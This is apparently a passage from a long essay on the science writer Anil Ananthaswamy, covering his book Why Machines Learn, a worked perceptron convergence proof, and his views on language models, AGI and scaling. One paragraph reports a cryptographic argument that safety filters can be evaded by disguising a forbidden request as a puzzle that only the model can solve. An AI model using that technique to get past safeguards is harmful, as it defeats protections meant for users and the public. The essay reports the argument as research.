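Other researchers have recovered the laws themselves by building in more assumptions. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of real orbits for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They required one part of the network to act as the force between two bodies, and they imposed Newton's second and third laws of motion (force equals mass times acceleration, and every force has an equal and opposite partner). Symbolic regression on that part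 then produced the correct law of gravitation, and the method also recovered the masses. This approach depends on knowing beforehand where in the network the equation should be.

With the right assumptions, a search for equations can also work with much less data. In *Celestial Machine Learning*, Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues (2023) used two years of computed positions of Mars and the Sun to find several equations close to that of an ellipse. They had set the program to try viewpoints centred on the Sun, the Earth and Mars, and they calculated distances from the apparent width of Mars, which Brahe could not have measured without a telescope. *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a program that recovered Kepler's third law from data on 13 planets and dwarf planets. Its input was the period and size of each orbit, so astronomers had already done most of Kepler's work.

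Ananthaswamy was right about the kind of network he was using. A shortage of data is less of an obstacle when a program has some of the right ideas built in, and Kepler also started with many of the right ideas.

### The perceptron convergence proof

Towards the end of the fellowship, the pandemic confined the fellows to their apartments. Ananthaswamy was no longer satisfied with writing code and wanted to understand why it worked, so he began watching lectures from MIT and Cornell. His favourite was a 2018 course by Kilian Weinberger of Cornell, which he described on the Mindscape Podcast as just a professor and his students, with "nothing slick about it".

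The mathematics that affected him most was a proof about the perceptron, which the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. A perceptron works like the alarm described earlier, except that it adds an adjustable constant, called the bias, to the weighted sum and outputs +1 if the total is above zero and −1 otherwise.

Ananthaswamy uses the example of telling handwritten 9s from 4s. A 20-by-20-pixel image is a list of 400 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in 400-dimensional space. If the 9s and 4s form separate clusters, a flat boundary can divide them, like a line between two groups of dots on paper. Rosenblatt had a procedure for finding such a boundary, and a few years later others proved that it always finds one if one exists.

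The theorem uses a vector *x* (a list of numbers) for the inputs, a vector *w* for the weights and *y* for the correct label, which is +1 or −1. The dot product *w*·*x* is calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The bias is included as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The perceptron is right when *y*(*w*·*x*) is positive. When that value is zero or negative, the procedure counts a mistake and replaces *w* with *w* + *yx*.

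Suppose that no input is longer than *R*, and that some vector *u* of length 1 separates the classes with margin γ, meaning that *y*(*u*·*x*) is at least γ for every example. No point then lies closer than γ to the boundary. The theorem is that a perceptron starting with all its weights at zero makes at most (*R*/γ)² mistakes, however many times it goes through the examples.

The proof follows two quantities as the mistakes add up. One is *u*·*w*, which measures how far the weights have moved in the right direction. Each correction adds *y*(*u*·*x*) to it, which is at least γ, so after *k* mistakes

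*u*·*w* ≥ *k*γ.

The other is the squared length of the weights. A correction changes it from |*w*|² to |*w*|² + 2*y*(*w*·*x*) + |*x*|². The middle term is never positive, because the procedure corrects the weights only after a mistake, and the last term is at most *R*². After *k* mistakes, therefore,

|*w*|² ≤ *kR*².

Since *u* has length 1, *u*·*w* cannot be greater than |*w*|. Combining the two results gives *k*γ ≤ |*w*| ≤ √*k* *R*, so √*k* ≤ *R*/γ and *k* ≤ (*R*/γ)². The mistakes have to stop because *u*·*w* grows at least in proportion to the number of mistakes, *k*, while |*w*| grows no faster than √*k*.

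Suppose the procedure starts with weights of (0, 0) and has two examples, (1, 2) with label +1 and (2, 1) with label −1. The dot product for (1, 2) is 0, which counts as a mistake, so the procedure adds (1, 2) and the weights become (1, 2). For (2, 1), the dot product is now 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, but the label is −1, so the procedure subtracts (2, 1) and the weights become (−1, 1). The dot products are then 1 for (1, 2) and −1 for (2, 1), so both examples are classified correctly after two corrections.

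Both inputs have squared length 1² + 2² = 5, so *R*² = 5. The best separating vector is (−1, 1)/√2, which gives a margin of 1/√2 for both examples, so γ² = 1/2. The bound is therefore 5 ÷ (1/2) = 10 mistakes, and the perceptron made only two.

The guarantee has limits. The procedure stops at the first boundary that works, which may pass very close to some of the points. Ananthaswamy pointed out to Carroll that a perceptron that separates cats from dogs will also label a horse as a cat or a dog. If no flat boundary exists, the corrections never end. For example, no straight line can separate one class at (0, 0) and (1, 1) from another at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Ananthaswamy recounts that a proof of this weakness nearly halted neural network research, because nobody in the 1960s knew how to train networks with more than one layer.

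He put the convergence proof in a coda to one of the book's chapters. He tells readers that they can skip it, but that he would not have written the book without it. He says he took this trick from Somerset Maugham's novel *The Razor's Edge*.

### Why Machines Learn

Ananthaswamy proposed the book in 2020, about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His proposal made clear that the book would contain a lot of mathematics, and he told Sean Carroll on the Mindscape Podcast that he had been fairly sure his editor would turn it down for that reason. Carroll, who had the same editor and had published books full of equations himself, joked that he had softened the editor up.

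*Why Machines Learn*, published in 2024, begins with a July 1958 New York Times report that the US Navy expected the perceptron's successors to walk, talk and be conscious. Rosenblatt told the newspaper that he could explain only in highly technical terms why the machine learned. Ananthaswamy's book includes the technical explanation that the newspaper left out.

The twelve chapters of *Why Machines Learn* go from the perceptron through vectors, probability and several methods that do not use neural networks, before reaching recent deep networks, which have many layers. Ananthaswamy says that some school algebra, calculus and trigonometry is enough to follow the book. He compares it to *The Theoretical Minimum*, Leonard Susskind's series of physics books. Including formulae was a big change from his earlier book *The Edge of Physics*, which had none. He also repeats ideas on purpose, sometimes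 in the same words, because he needed several passes to learn them.

He tells the history through people, as in his earlier books. He told Carroll about Bernard Widrow, a young Stanford professor, and Ted Hoff, a student who came to see Widrow about a PhD. In two hours at the blackboard, they devised a method for training an artificial neuron. The supply rooms had closed for the weekend, so they bought parts at an electronics shop and had a working neuron by Monday. Ananthaswamy considers their method the true forerunner of backpropagation, the procedure for training today's deep networks.

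Matt Hodgson reviewed the book for Physics World in August 2024, in *Goats, sports cars and game shows*. He found the amount of mathematics unusual for popular science but thought Ananthaswamy handled it well, with frequent recaps and simple examples that answer questions just as the reader thinks of them. He warned that readers would have to put in time and effort. Penguin Random House quotes New Scientist calling the book a "skillful primer", but that praise is less independent because Ananthaswamy had worked for the magazine for so long.

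The physicist David Gross, a Nobel laureate, objected to the title. In the Into the Impossible Podcast episode *Are We Stuck With AI We Don't Understand?*, Ananthaswamy recalled telling Gross that the algorithm is how a machine learns and the mathematics is why. Gross replied that there was no why, only how. Ananthaswamy now calls the title "a writerly conceit", but he gives up too easily on the perceptron, since the proof explains why the corrections must end, which the procedure alone does not. His case is weaker for deep networks because, as he says in the prologue, simple mathematics cannot account for everything they do, and some of their behaviour seems to contradict long-standing ideas in the field.

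Some readers complained that the book rushes through the last decade of deep learning, which is what most people now mean by AI. They have a point, because the last two chapters and the epilogue take up only about 85 of its roughly 430 pages. Ananthaswamy wanted to show that machine learning is much more than ChatGPT, and the older methods suit his approach because their mathematics is simple enough to explain in full. But a reader who wants to know how chatbots work will find little about them, and only late in the book.

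## What he says about AI: public understanding, safety and the limits of language models

Since *Why Machines Learn* came out, Ananthaswamy has given much of his attention to large language models (LLMs), which the book covers only near the end. LLMs are the neural networks behind chatbots, and they learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment.

For part of this time he was journalist-in-residence at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. Webb (2024) introduced him by that title on the podcast Science in Parallel, and according to Wikipedia he held the post until April 2025. He has also given a TED talk on AI and intelligence. Since 2026 he has been a professor of practice at IIT Madras, a post for people who bring professional experience instead of a research career. *Professors-of-Practice*, from the Wadhwani School of Data Science and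 Artificial Intelligence, lists him with three others, while the institute's Centre for Responsible AI describes him as a science writer. The second description is a better guide to his opinions on AI, which are those of a well-informed reporter who has built small networks himself.

### Reporting on language models

Ananthaswamy is a contributing writer at the online science magazine Quanta. In January 2024 he wrote "New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text", about a theory that the biggest language models learn enough skills to understand the words they process. If the theory is right, these models are more than "stochastic parrots", a term critics use for programs that string words together by probability without understanding them.

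A year later he wrote "Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations", about results that suggest a hard limit on what LLMs can do. LLMs struggle with compositional tasks, in which they have to solve several smaller problems and combine the answers. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand is one such task. It takes sixteen single-digit multiplications, plus carrying and adding, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong.

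Ananthaswamy was reporting other people's research in both articles, so the difference between them doesn't mean that he changed his mind within a year. The two findings are also compatible, because a model, like many people, could understand a paragraph and still fail at long multiplication.

His April 2025 article is about researchers who want models to work less in words. An LLM normally ends each pass through its network by choosing one word, which becomes part of the next input. The network's internal result is a list of thousands of numbers, and choosing a word discards most of that detail. Letting the model continue with the numbers might work better, but people would not be able to read its working as they can when it is written in words.

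In October 2025 he wrote about V-JEPA, a system that learns about the physical world from ordinary videos. His reporting here overlaps with his own views. In December he told the physicist Brian Keating, host of the Into the Impossible Podcast, that he was most intrigued by work on models that build an abstract picture of their surroundings and use it to make predictions. He thinks brains work in much this way, an idea he traces to writing *The Man Who Wasn't There*.

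In June 2025 Ananthaswamy posted on the social network Bluesky that writers are now often asked whether they will use AI for the writing itself, and that his answer is no. He is not against the idea in principle, but "it undercuts the very reason I became a writer". This reason is personal and fits his decision to leave software engineering. Better models would not change it, because it doesn't depend on how well they write.

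### Mathematics for regulators

In *How Did We Get Here?*, Ananthaswamy argues against leaving the deployment of machine learning to its practitioners, such as those at big companies. He wants policymakers, teachers, science communicators and users to understand the mathematics too. To use or regulate a "powerful, disruptive, and potentially dangerous technology" effectively, he says, people need to understand the source of its power and its limitations, and mathematics is key to understanding both.

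Ananthaswamy does not expect government ministers to be able to design neural networks. When Rangaswami (2025) asked him in *Quick Answers to Quick Questions* what mathematics the industry needs, he said that a basic understanding of linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics is enough to choose sensibly between models and data sets. He said that designing new algorithms takes far more, including optimisation and information theory.

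Most of this mathematics describes how a network learns, but a regulator usually wants to know what a particular network will do. Ruthenis (2023) drew this distinction in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, writing that researchers understand the network's design and training process but not the specific algorithms that the trained network runs. Nobody can read the rule off a trillion weights, as anyone can with the two weights of the alarm described earlier. Vafa and colleagues knew exactly how they had trained their network on planetary orbits, but they still had to run experiments to discover that it had not learned Newton's law.

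Ananthaswamy told Keating that there is no agreed explanation of why very large neural networks work as well as they do on new data. According to older statistical theory, networks with so many weights should overfit badly. The AI blog The Algorithmic Bridge quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how neural networks work.

Still, a good reply could be made on his behalf: a regulator can set sensible rules without predicting each answer, and some mathematics helps with that. Suppose a company tests a medical chatbot on 3,000 questions and finds no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be one in a thousand, because a chatbot with that rate would pass the test about 5 per cent of the time (0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05). At a million questions a day, it could give 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Even this calculation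 assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people really ask and were not in the model's training data.

Chatbots come with filters meant to block certain information. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Large language models* describes a December 2025 article on cryptographers who argue mathematically that such systems can never be completely safe. One reason is that a filter normally has less computing power than the model it protects, so a user can disguise a forbidden request as a puzzle that only the model can solve. By this argument, no company could comply with a law that required a perfect filter.

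Ananthaswamy is right that AI regulators need some mathematics, but probability and statistics would help them much more than the perceptron convergence proof, and they can hire people who know these subjects. Similarly, drug regulators sometimes approve a medicine without knowing how it works, because they know how to judge a trial.

### Safety and the argument with Karen Hao

Ananthaswamy has said less about safety than about how the models work. In April 2025 he told Rangaswami that safe AI depends on what companies build into their systems, how people use them and what safeguards are in place. He thought AI would spread into almost everything with an "unprecedented scale and speed" that set it apart from earlier technologies such as the internet. He said misuse had also become easier, citing deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings. He added that deep networks are black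 boxes, so any kind of safety that depends on interpreting them is harder to ensure. He also expected job losses as AI took over easily automated mental tasks, basic coding and simple manual work.

Most of these views were common among people who follow AI, but Ananthaswamy made a more unusual remark to Keating in December. He dislikes the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements, because the same procedure produces the true ones. But he could imagine a machine that uses internal predictions to keep track of its own state, as he believes people do. If those predictions were wrong, the machine would be "hallucinating about itself". He thought simple versions of such a machine were not far off and said, "I don't even want to imagine where that will go."

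He did not go on to say whether such a machine might be dangerous. He also did not discuss with Rangaswami, Carroll or Keating whether AI could take control away from people, or whether governments should limit the most powerful models, though he may have done so elsewhere. The notes to an episode of the venture capital podcast TechSurge list a chapter on the disagreement between the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun over artificial general intelligence (AGI), and include the question "should we be concerned", but not his answer.

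In late 2025, he also joined the journalist Karen Hao on a panel about AGI. According to the Bangalore Literature Festival's account, Hao defined AGI as a theoretical system that would match people across a wide variety of tasks. She added that there is no good way to measure what people can do, so companies can define AGI to suit their audience.

Ananthaswamy thought current AI was narrow. People can form an abstract idea while working on one problem and apply it in a different field. He said of that kind of intelligence, "We are nowhere close to that." The contrast is fair for a program that recognises faces but less so for an LLM, which can translate a letter, correct a computer program and explain a proof without retraining.

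Hao argued that nobody should be trying to build AGI. In her view, a company that sells an "everything machine" cannot make it safe, because the company cannot anticipate everything people will do with it. A system with one well-defined job is easier to test. She also objected that the pursuit of AGI was concentrating so much money and power in a few companies.

Ananthaswamy replied that there is a tension between what companies do and human curiosity. He said that curiosity has produced almost everything in science and technology, and that people won't be able to stop it. According to the festival's report, he was also sometimes terrified about how AI might develop. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and the reporter doesn't say what frightened him.

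His reply does not really answer Hao's point. Curiosity may explain why people study machine learning, but training a very large model also takes enormous amounts of money, which governments and investors can withhold. The history Ananthaswamy tells supports her. He told Keating that neural network research "fell off a cliff" in the 1970s, when funding dried up after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their criticism of the perceptron. Hinton and a few others kept going, but the research slowed a great deal. In the same interview, Ananthaswamy agreed that the money going into LLMs had probably reduced funding for other approaches.

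### The case against scaling alone

Companies have improved LLMs largely by scaling, which means making them bigger and training them with more data and computing power. In April 2025 Ananthaswamy called the outcome a "wild card". He told Rangaswami that scaling had produced amazing results, but that LLMs might have limitations that were impossible to overcome.

By November he was firmer, telling Carroll on the Mindscape Podcast that scaling up LLMs alone would not lead to general intelligence. His two main reasons were that LLMs cannot guarantee a correct answer and that they need enormous amounts of data. He also said that they cannot deal with questions about patterns missing from their training data. All of these remarks predate the mathematical results of 2026, which are relevant to each part of the argument.

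#### Correctness

At each step, an LLM assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Ananthaswamy's example is "The dog ate my", where the next word should be "homework". Suppose a model gives "homework" a probability of 90 per cent. If the program picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, it will pick a different word a tenth of the time. Always picking the most likely word would remove the randomness, but Ananthaswamy pointed out that this word is not guaranteed to be the right one.

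Even a low error rate can make a mistake likely over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37).

This is true, but it is a weak argument against general intelligence. People make mistakes too, and AGI as Hao defined it only has to match people. A reliable checker can also provide the guarantee. If it tests each of the 100 steps and makes the model redo any that fail, the model will get every step right after about 101 attempts in total, on average. Quanta Magazine described this way of working in a June 2026 article on the mathematician Terence Tao. Automated proof-checkers, which verify every step of a proof, let mathematicians break a problem into small pieces, solve them one by one and put them back together, confident that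 each is correct.

People can also check AI proofs. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Artificial intelligence* ran an article on an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Experts had worked through this proof, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs.

With a reliable checker of either kind, it does not matter how many mistakes the model makes before it reaches a correct answer. Ananthaswamy was correct about the models, but the limit he described does not restrict what people can achieve with them. His point still holds where no such checker exists. No program can confirm that a medical diagnosis or a news report is true by checking that each line follows from the last.

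#### Data

Ananthaswamy criticizes LLMs for learning far less from each example than people do. He told Carroll that scaling has worked so far because training needs almost no human input. A company collects text from the internet, hides the next word and has the network guess it. He told Keating that the freely available text had largely run out. Good data was still privately held, but privacy and copyright would make it hard to use. Models could also generate text for other models to learn from, but they might eventually, in a phrase he had heard, "choke on their own exhaust".

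The comparison with people is not quite fair. The India Forum's *Beyond Big Data* (2026), an essay with a similar view of LLMs, points out that biology constrains how people learn language. A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, whereas an LLM starts with random weights. A trained LLM can also pick up a new task from a few examples in a user's request, but its weights do not change and it keeps nothing afterwards. Ananthaswamy regards this inability to keep learning as one of the main problems new algorithms will have to fix.

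Needing a lot of data makes a model expensive, but it prevents progress only where the data is unavailable. Usable data is easier to get in mathematics, because a proof-checker can test machine-generated examples and remove many of the bad ones. It is harder to get for physical work. Humanoid robots still struggled with "the small stuff" in March 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, probably partly because no collection of recorded hand movements is as large as the internet.

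#### Questions beyond the training data

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with what Ananthaswamy said about new questions, because no such proof existed for the AI to find in its training data. The hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and both concern the zeros of a function that encodes the primes. Under the Riemann hypothesis, every zero that matters has a real part of exactly 1/2. Under the weaker version, the real parts only have to stay below some fixed number less than 1. One mathematician told Quanta Magazine that the implications of the proof were "staggering".

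Ananthaswamy could answer that he meant something harder. He and Carroll were discussing Kepler, who had to come up with a new way to describe the planets' motion. Ananthaswamy repeated a test he had heard someone propose, in which an LLM knows only the physics published up to 1915 and has to come up with Einstein's theory of relativity. He called that "impossible at this point". The proof does not settle whether an LLM could do this, since mathematicians had already posed the question that the AI answered.

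This defence saves part of his claim, since finding the right question may well be harder for an LLM than answering it. But he had also told Carroll that LLMs are not the kind of system that can answer questions about patterns missing from their data, and that is no longer tenable for mathematics. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in Quanta Magazine in August 2026 that the models do not reason as people do. She may be right, but that doesn't support his claim, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how the model found it.

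#### Two or three breakthroughs

Ananthaswamy told Carroll that it was very unlikely that LLMs would get there, but added, "you never say no with these things". He first put the field "one or two steps away" from an AI that could handle unfamiliar questions, with each step comparable to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. A moment later his hunch was "two or three breakthroughs" before something transformative. These estimates sound much closer than "nowhere close", as he put it on the festival panel. The statements are consistent if he was counting the ideas still needed in the estimates and judging present abilities on the panel, since a single idea could arrive next month or take decades.

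Taken literally, his claim that scaling *alone* will not be enough is hard to test against the AI of 2026. By then, the training he described to Carroll, in which a model guesses hidden words in text from the internet, was already only the first stage. Companies also rewarded models for reaching answers that an automatic check could confirm, and connected them to outside tools. He did not say what would count as a breakthrough, so his supporters could call training with automatic checks the first of the two or three breakthroughs, while his critics could call it more scaling.
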